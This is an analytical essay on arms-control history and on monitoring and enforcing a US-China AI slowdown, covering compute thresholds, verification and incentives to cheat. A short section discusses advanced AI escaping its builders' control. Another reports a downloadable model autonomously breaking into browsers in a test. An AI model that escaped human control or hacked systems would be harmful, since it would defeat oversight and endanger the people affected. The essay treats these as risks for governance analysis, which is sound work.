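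American diplomats held firm on their final demand but also looked for ways to make it easier for the Soviet Union to accept. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, favoured letting the Soviet Union salvage some of its investment for other uses and issuing a joint statement on the ABM Treaty.

The change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered at least as much. Gorbachev's predecessors had ignored the same complaints, but he wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over his generals. An unfinished radar was worth little to him compared with these aims.

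A later case supports this explanation. The United States complained at least as persistently about Russia's 9M729 missile, but Ford recounts that Russia moved from testing to production and deployment. Russia wanted the missile and had less interest in good relations with Washington. Pressure without force seems to work when the violator wants something from its accuser more than it wants the weapon.

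### Small breaches and powerful violators

The response to a violation also depends on its scale and on who committed it. When South Korea admitted its secret enrichment experiment in 2004, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the UN Security Council. The board did report Iraq in 1991, which had run a huge secret programme and had just lost a war.

However, a serious breach does not always bring punishment. After Syria used chemical weapons, Russia protected it in the Security Council, and in 2017 its vetoes ended the international investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. The Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and in practice they and their close allies have had little to fear from the formal procedures of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, though other states have sometimes punished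 them independently. From these cases, we cannot fully separate the effect of a breach's seriousness from the effect of the violator's alliances. South Korea, for example, had committed a small breach and was also an American ally.

Most members of a large treaty may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Roberts points out that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian states showed little interest in making Iraq comply.

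In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked largely because the United States and the Soviet Union enforced it together. Although they were rivals, both wanted few other states to have nuclear weapons, and each was willing to restrain its own allies. This gives some reason to think that the United States and China could jointly enforce limits on AI in other countries. It gives less reason to think that limits on the two of them would hold, because no stronger power could enforce them.

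### Do earlier violations encourage new ones?

A weak response may also affect states that were not involved. Kaplow tests part of this idea in the conference paper *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*. He argues that many states keep an agreement only as long as they expect most others to, so each newly discovered case of cheating makes another more likely.

Kaplow's data cover members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 to 2010, except the five that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. For each member in each year, he records whether it was seeking nuclear weapons. He measures the treaty's track record as the change over the previous three years in the number of members seeking them. He uses logistic regression to relate the two, controlling for wealth, technical help, recent wars, rivals, allies and type of government.

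In the model with all these controls, each additional violator in the three-year trend almost doubled a member's odds of seeking nuclear weapons. Most members' odds are so low that this hardly matters, but for a state that resembled past violators, a change from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one raised the probability that it would seek them by about 25 percentage points. The trend had no clear effect in years when fewer than about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. Kaplow argues that this is because a clean record doesn't reassure members if inspectors could not have found a violation.

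The 25-point figure is probably too high. A state's own programme seems to count towards the trend that is supposed to explain it, which would make the two rise together automatically. The relationship still held when Kaplow counted only violations outside the state's own region, but he doesn't report its size in that test. The results also depend on nine violators. Since the trend is the same for every member in a given year, it may partly reflect other worldwide changes, such as the end of the Cold War.

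Kaplow measures how many states cheated and does not test whether punishing them discouraged others. The political scientist Nicholas Miller came closer to testing that in a 2014 study of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but Miller argues that they work mainly by deterring states from starting one. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that cut off aid to states acquiring certain nuclear technology. After that, states that depended on American trade or protection mostly avoided starting programmes. The few governments that still started programmes were isolated and had less to lose, and sanctions seldom persuaded them to stop.

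Suppose ten governments are tempted to build a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters eight. If the other two go ahead and sanctions stop neither, the recorded success rate of imposed sanctions is zero, although the threat prevented eight programmes.

Miller supports this argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. But states that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, and so have less need for a bomb. Even so, his argument explains why North Korea and Iran, which had few ties to the United States left to lose, continued their programmes under heavy sanctions.

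### The disclosure dilemma

Other states usually want to see the evidence before they help punish a violator, but publishing it can reveal a spy or show the violator which signals to hide next time. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. The United States hardly faced it over the Krasnoyarsk radar, since the building was visible from space and the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit in 1987. It did face the dilemma over the 9M729 missile, because its case depended on secret flight-test data.

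A government that withholds its evidence has to rely on its reputation to be believed. Roberts describes how the United States damaged its reputation. In the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Asia, and many friendly governments did not believe it. In 1998 it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and failed to convince critics that the plant had been doing weapons work. Roberts adds that allies may find it easier to question the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

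Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international body can reduce the problem by receiving intelligence in confidence and checking it independently. They found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it improved its protection of secrets. But if the evidence stays confidential, the accused state may be unable to answer the charges. In 2008 the agency questioned Iran about documents that suggested past weapons work. Some of the governments that supplied the documents would not let the agency give Iran copies, and Iran called the documents forgeries.

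Exposing a violation may also encourage other states to cheat. If Kaplow is right that states cheat more when they believe others are cheating, an accusation that brings no punishment could do more harm than silence. A government therefore needs a response ready before it publishes its evidence.

### Military strikes

Koch and colleagues conclude from three of their four cases that threatening military action may be the most effective way to make a determined violator comply. Carrying out the threat has had mixed results.

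Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, and historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led air campaign failed to eliminate Iraq's forbidden weapons, leaving inspectors to deal with the rest. Koch and colleagues judge that the American and British air strikes of December 1998, meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, were counterproductive. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

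Other cases give more support to using force. Syria is not known to have built another reactor after Israel bombed its first in 2007. Some people argue that Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 because it feared being invaded as Iraq had been, although sanctions had been hurting Libya for years.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 badly damaged its main enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months, while in July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check that material since. The bombing made it harder for Iran to enrich uranium quickly, but it left other states knowing much less about the uranium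 Iran already had.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither went ahead. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so a threat by either China or the United States to use force against the other would be even harder to believe.

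## Could an AI slowdown be monitored without exposing too much?

Neither the United States nor China could credibly threaten force over an AI agreement, so each would need to detect a violation early enough to respond by resuming its own development. They have not yet agreed to any limit that would need such monitoring.

### What governments have agreed

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation. Afterwards, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership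 (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Before the next round of the dialogue, due in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods of testing AI models. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no AI commitment by either side. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any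 limit on AI development. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

Much about the incident channel is also undecided. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the talks to settle reporting deadlines and the consequences of failing to report.

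The United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the US, to keep humans involved in major military operations. They have not agreed to limit AI training, research or compute, or to allow inspections. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

### The most detailed draft

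The fullest draft of a slowdown agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would hold back AI this capable until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

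The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover new models well below the current frontier.

The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute, the draft also bans some research and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

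Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but could become less effective as AI advances. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### What can other countries see?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing secrets that would make the deal too dangerous. For AI, how hard cheating is to detect depends heavily on how large a training run the agreement allows.

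The table estimates what a secret three-month run would need, assuming that each H100 does 10^15 useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. It uses the 2025 price.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Cost of chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 130 | $4 million | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | $400 million | 18 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 130,000 | $4 billion | 180 megawatts |

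A 180-megawatt site needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a major power connection, much of which is visible by satellite, but a 0.2-megawatt site could fit in an ordinary office building. Developing frontier models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues argue that this makes verification practical. However, a cheat could exceed their proposed limit with about 130 chips.

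Such a violation might not matter much, since a model slightly over the limit would still be weaker than many that exist today. Building a decisive system in secret would probably take far more chips. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, which is why the draft sets its limit so low.

Inspectors could also detect cheating by counting the most advanced chips as they leave the factory, since only a few companies can make them. This would work best if the count began before many chips went missing. It would also need China's cooperation, because China is building its own chip industry. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy.

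Even a complete count of chips would leave some violations hard to find:

- Algorithmic research: a better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and files, yet it lets a permitted amount of compute produce a stronger model.
- Dispersed compute: a developer can split a run between companies or countries so that no single site looks suspicious.
- Purpose: the same chips can serve customers, train a forbidden model or analyse military intelligence, and from outside these uses can look alike.
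- Compute after training: some models solve harder problems when they have more computing time to work on each answer, so a limit on training does not fully limit what they can do.

Two surveys in 2025 reviewed methods that could fill these gaps. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but some of the technology still needed to be built or tested against determined cheats. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances. Both can be true, because a device can be feasible before anyone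 has built one that a rival government would trust. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first, which suggests they don't think remote methods are ready.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows why monitoring would have to improve every month if the United States and China stopped improving their AI systems but kept buying chips. The paper tests ideas like Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the two countries to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

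The model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge from the leader. In a simplified version, if the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up after this many months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

- G is the gap in capability between them.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research.
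- δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

As a follower closes the gap, it has less left to copy from the leader, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to overtake a leader that stopped. In the full model, this implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

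During the pause, the gap stays the same but the follower's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day. A programme that starts on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months for one that starts after a year and 5.7 months for one that starts after two.

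Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the baseline example, each gets 2.5 units from mutual restraint, before the cost of monitoring, and 1 unit from a race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 units unless the other side detects it in time to respond, in which case it gets 1 unit. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, where p is the chance of timely detection. If p is above about 32 percent, cheating is worth less than mutual restraint.

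To have a 32 percent chance of detecting an active cheat within 12 months, the monitoring system needs a yield of 0.032 findings per month. For the same chance within 5.7 months, it needs 0.067. Each country loses 27 units per unit of yield and gains only 1.5 units from cooperation, so neither will accept a yield above 0.056. That is too low to reach 32 percent once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

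| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

In the last row, the follower is still six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much, even this agreement could start.

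These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict how long a real pause would last. The more robust point is that if compute keeps growing, a stable gap between the two countries' published models can hide a rapid fall in the time available to respond. An agreement that also froze the amount of compute would stop that fall in this model, but it would cost both economies far more.

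The example also assumes a lower standard of security than most governments would want. At 32 percent detection, cheating stops being worthwhile on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of timely detection would need a yield of 0.19 even on the first day. That is more than three times what either side would accept, so the agreement could never start. Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty was closer to this stricter one.

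The model's assumption that the follower wins once it passes the paused leader works in the opposite direction. Even if the leader ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months, it would still be the first to build a system better than top human experts. Cheating is decisive in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### What inspectors would learn

Gan's model includes the cost of inspectors and equipment but leaves out the secrets a country reveals when it is monitored. If including those secrets raised the cost of monitoring by 75 percent, the baseline agreement could not start.

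Monitoring an AI slowdown could easily expose valuable secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor might need to examine to check the size of a training run, including the number of chips, the connections between them, the network traffic and the training work itself. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how its best laboratories train their models.

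The most sensitive secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them has the model, whereas a Soviet inspector could not carry an American missile home. Algorithmic secrets are nearly as valuable and short enough for a person to remember. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, so Washington would be particularly worried about leaks. China would worry about inspectors seeing how well its domestic chips work and where export controls hurt most.

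Leaks would also make the agreement harder to monitor. In Gan's simplified model, every 10 percent increase in diffusion shortens the follower's catch-up time by about 0.6 months. Inspections that revealed training methods would therefore reduce the warning time they were meant to provide. The transparent research that Plan A calls for could have the same effect.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

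The INF negotiators dealt with a similar problem by using an X-ray scanner that measured one stage of a missile and showed little else. Several proposals would do the same for AI with cryptography. One design, which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights.
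2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show which run produced their fingerprints.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats small parts of that run and reports whether the fingerprints match.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of a country's declared chips were working on a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling can't find undeclared chips, so it works only alongside a reliable count of all the country's chips. Both sides would also have to trust the chips and the computer that checks them, and either government might suspect the other of tampering.

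A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true, such as "this run used less than 10^24 FLOP", without revealing why. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what a single exchange reveals, but points out that a long series of individually harmless answers can still be informative. Regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and could store them to analyse years later with better AI.

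In the 2021 article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman warned more generally that tools that make cheating easier to detect usually make other secrets easier to collect too, so states need to be able to show that they control what they gather. Daley turns this into a design requirement called filterability, which means that the inspected country should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

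### Battleships, missiles or biology?

AI resembles different weapons depending on what an agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | Closest precedent | How other countries could detect cheating | What inspectors would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres of enormous size | Battleships between the wars | Satellites, power use and chip sales | Little, since they may not need to enter |
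| Very large runs in existing data centres | Missiles under the INF Treaty | Access to the site or its chips | Commercial and military work, unless the tools filter it out |
| Small runs and algorithmic research | Biological weapons | Mainly whistleblowers and spies | Much of a laboratory's ordinary work |

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes all three kinds of limit, but its low threshold and research ban make it depend heavily on the third. Negotiators could make monitoring easier by banning only runs above, say, 10^26 FLOP, but that would restrain developers less, and the limit would soon need lowering. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the limit would have to fall by a factor of eight in three years to remain as strict. A secret three-month run at the new limit would then need about 1,600 H100s instead of 13,000, and an agreement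 that began in the second row of the table would move towards the third.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states will agree on effective inspections for AI. They seem right about research and small training runs, but they are too pessimistic about the largest data centres, which are easier to find than a biological laboratory and depend on chips that only a few companies can make.

Better technology might not make even these agreements acceptable. In early 1963, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than scientific ones. The talks failed to ban underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. Daley expects something similar with AI. A country that fears spying will restrict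 access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, but argue that racing to build superintelligence would be more dangerous. This argument will persuade only governments that share their view of the risk. They also propose phasing in the agreement and developing tamper-resistant chip features that would reduce the need for inspections. The INF Treaty shows that engineers can sometimes greatly reduce what an inspection exposes, though they had only a few missile designs to deal with, and those designs did not change every few months.

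Daley suggests starting with a weaker agreement, under which each country declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, with no cap on what either builds. Experts from both countries could begin testing the necessary tools before formal negotiations. Scientists spent two decades on similar work to prepare the monitoring system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but that pace would be far too slow for AI. Even this agreement would appeal to the leading country only if it doubted that a small lead could become permanent.

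## How strong would the incentives be to cheat on or leave an AI slowdown?

The United States and China would both be strongly tempted to cheat on a slowdown if a few months of secret AI development could put one of them ahead for good, and each would fear that the other was already cheating. They would gain much less from cheating if such a lead would soon disappear. The temptation therefore depends on how far apart the two countries are now and on whether a small lead would grow.

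### How large is the gap between the United States and China?

American models are ahead of Chinese ones, probably by several months. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score, found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Its data end in December 2025. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind. Import AI (2026) quotes a British government estimate that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

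Other measures suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. Both kinds of measure can be right, since a small difference in scores may take months to close. The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat leading American models at one type of programming, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. Days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. These comparisons leave out most of the models that companies have built but not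 released, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

The difference in compute is clearer. About 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, Chinese developers would work at about 37 percent of the American speed in an open race, all else equal.

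The United States and China would have different reasons to defect. The United States could leave openly and expect to win the race that followed, much as it left the ABM Treaty when Russia was too poor to compete. China would do badly in an open race, so it has more reason to stay in the agreement, but also more reason to cheat secretly if it wants to catch up.

### Would a small secret lead grow?

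AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading American developer, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

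If better AI keeps making research faster, a lead becomes more valuable even if it doesn't get any longer. Suppose two countries have equal resources and follow the same path, with one three months ahead. The leader stays three months ahead, but those three months contain more and more progress.

| Pace of research compared with the past | Progress in a three-month lead, in months at the old pace |
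|---|---|
| Same | 3 |
| Twice as fast | 6 |
| Four times as fast | 12 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up could compound very quickly. However, she also points out that each new improvement takes more work, because researchers find the easy ones first. She estimates that AI may now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive just to keep overall progress at twice the old rate. Thomas Kwa argues that faster programming produces less extra research than it seems to, because AI does not speed up some of the other work. For example, if half of a researcher's work is programming and the other half can't go any faster, even instant programming would only double the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his argument.

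A secret programme would also be short of compute. In Cotra's simplified model, labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of each. A secret programme with as many researchers as an open one but a tenth of the chips would work at about 32 percent of the open programme's speed. If AI systems did most of the work, the shortage of chips would reduce labour too, and the speed would fall to 10 percent. The secret programme would then need 30 months to make three months of ordinary progress.

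However, even a slow programme gains on a rival that has stopped. A secret lead is most likely to compound if the programme is large, but a large programme is also easier to detect. To build such a lead, a small programme would need to go undetected for years, have much better algorithms than its rival, or secretly use declared data centres.

### What could a cheat use without being found out?

Germany's secret tank designs were of little use until it could build tanks in large numbers, which it could not hide for long. Some uses of AI are similar. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. A country that wanted to replace much of its workforce with such agents, or run a large army of robots, would need enormous data centres and many people to operate them, which other countries would probably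 notice.

Hacking needs far less. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox web browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. A government with a stronger secret model might read its rival's messages for months before anyone noticed. It could also use the model to analyse intelligence, plan military operations or design weapons, and the rival would see only that the government was making better decisions.

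A weaker capability can be worth more than a powerful one if it is harder to detect. Suppose a large AI workforce is worth 5 units a year, but the rival has an 80 percent chance each year of discovering it and then cancels the advantage. The advantage lasts 1.25 years on average and is worth 6.25 units in total. A hacking system worth only 2 units a year, with a 20 percent yearly chance of discovery, lasts five years on average and is worth 10 units.

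The cheat, however, gains only from the difference between its secret model and the models that the agreement allows, and ordinary models such as GLM 5.3 can already do some of this work. Victims also find and repair the flaws that hackers exploit, and heavy use of the secret model would raise suspicion. Unlike the cheat in Coe and Vaynman's theoretical model, a state with a secret AI system would often have no reason to reveal it, so its rival might never be able to respond. The temptation to cheat for modest, lasting advantages is therefore stronger than the historical cases suggest, but a decisive advantage would probably still require activity on a scale that others could see.

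### What if both sides fear losing control?

Some researchers think advanced AI might escape the control of the government that builds it, a risk that governments don't expect from a forbidden missile. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard human loss of control as the default outcome of building AI much smarter than people in the near future. If they are right, a state that cheated by building such AI would endanger itself as well as its rival.

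Adding this danger to Gan's example shows how it affects the incentives. In that example, each side gets 2.5 units from mutual restraint and 1 from a race, and an undetected cheat gets 3.2. We also assume that a country gets nothing if it restrains itself while the other races. A sceptical government sees no danger. A worried one thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if one country races and 15 percent if both do, and that it would lose 10 units in a catastrophe.

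| | Sceptic, if the rival restrains itself | Sceptic, if the rival races | Worried government, if the rival restrains itself | Worried government, if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Race | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | −0.5 |

The sceptic does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The worried government prefers restraint as long as its rival also holds back, even if it could cheat undetected. If both governments are worried, monitoring mainly has to reassure them, which is much easier than deterring a state that wants to cheat. In this example, a government no longer wants to cheat once it thinks that racing while its rival holds back carries more than a 7 percent chance of catastrophe.

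If only one government is worried, the other still wants to cheat. The worried government expects this and races too, because racing is worth −0.5 to it and holding back while its rival races is worth −1. Stronger fear can make its position worse. If it thought a second racer would raise the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent, racing would be worth −1.5, so it would hold back while its rival went ahead. A sceptical rival that knew this would have no reason to fear that the worried government would race in response.

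A government can also believe in the danger but trust its own developers more than foreign ones. Then it behaves more like the sceptic when it considers cheating.

Neither government has publicly treated the danger as a reason to stop. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). But Chinese experts told Chen (*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026) that the winner of a race could not escape the risks, and Xi has called for AI to remain under human control. A serious accident could change both governments' views, though it might frighten one much more than the other.

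### How would an agreement end?

Parties also need to know when the limits will stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending the limits mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

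Finke assumes that NATO members and China cap the compute used for training, that the United States is about seven months ahead, and that no member can shut down another's AI. He judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four standards, in order of importance:

- Accuracy: does the condition show that the danger has really fallen?
- Sovereignty: can a government still leave if its view of the risks changes?
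- Verifiability: can everyone tell when the condition has been met?
- Precedent: has something similar worked before?

No single condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to give it that power. Finke therefore recommends combining conditions. The limits would hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing them. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

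He bases the four months on the case of a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to compete but still has to build a data centre. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The notice period gives less protection against a member that already has data centres. On the assumptions used earlier for H100 chips, a site with 130,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations about nine days after the notice expired.

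If the agreement lasts for a fixed period, waiting is more attractive than cheating at first, because a government can expect to resume development lawfully when the period ends. Cheating becomes more attractive towards the end, because there is less of the agreement left to lose. If a government that cheats would lose 1.5 units for each year without the agreement, it risks 4.5 units with three years left but only 1.5 in the final year. This problem would be smaller if members expected to renew the agreement.

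### Would China accept permanent second place?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress if China refuses a deal that slows both countries.

Chinese commentators already suspect that a slowdown would lock in the American lead. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"* (2026), whose title compares the idea to a famous banquet laid as a trap, interprets the American position as being willing to slow down for safety, provided China cannot narrow the gap. Japan also supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, since it left the naval treaties when Britain and the United States refused it equality. But Japan had accepted an inferior position for 12 years, so China might accept one for a limited period, especially if an open race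 would leave it further behind.

Restricting China's supply of chips is the most obvious way to slow its AI development. Stewart cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in that supply. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and other American measures take effect. Cutting off chips could also meet Iklé's requirement that punishment leave a cheating state worse off than it was before.

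One objection is that smugglers get chips into China, and Stewart reports trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, add that the current controls weaken American firms' incentive to invest. The threat will also weaken as China's chip industry grows, and China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports.

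The United States would also have to show that it would stop throttling if China complied. It tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, when there was no slowdown agreement to enforce. If China expects restrictions whatever it does, it has little reason to cooperate. Saddam Hussein was in the same position when he concluded that sanctions would never end. Koch and colleagues also found that governments often break agreements they were forced to accept. Throttling might get China to negotiate, but China would have more reason to stay in an agreement that let it reach equality with the United States under a shared limit. Those terms would require the United States to give up its lead, which Trump has said he wants to keep.

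### Elections and secrecy

An American president who opposed the agreement could leave it, as Trump left the Iran deal. There is also opposition in Congress, where House Speaker Mike Johnson believes the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). But an election can also bring in a government that wants limits, and American voters and legislators could make it harder for a president to leave a popular agreement.

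China's policy may be steadier because it has no competitive national elections, but Xi or his eventual successor could reverse it with little open debate. China's press would be unlikely to expose a secret programme. Chinese companies do publish the weights of many of their best models, so foreigners can test them, while the best American models are mostly closed. But foreigners can test only what a company chose to release, and they would learn little about military work from it.

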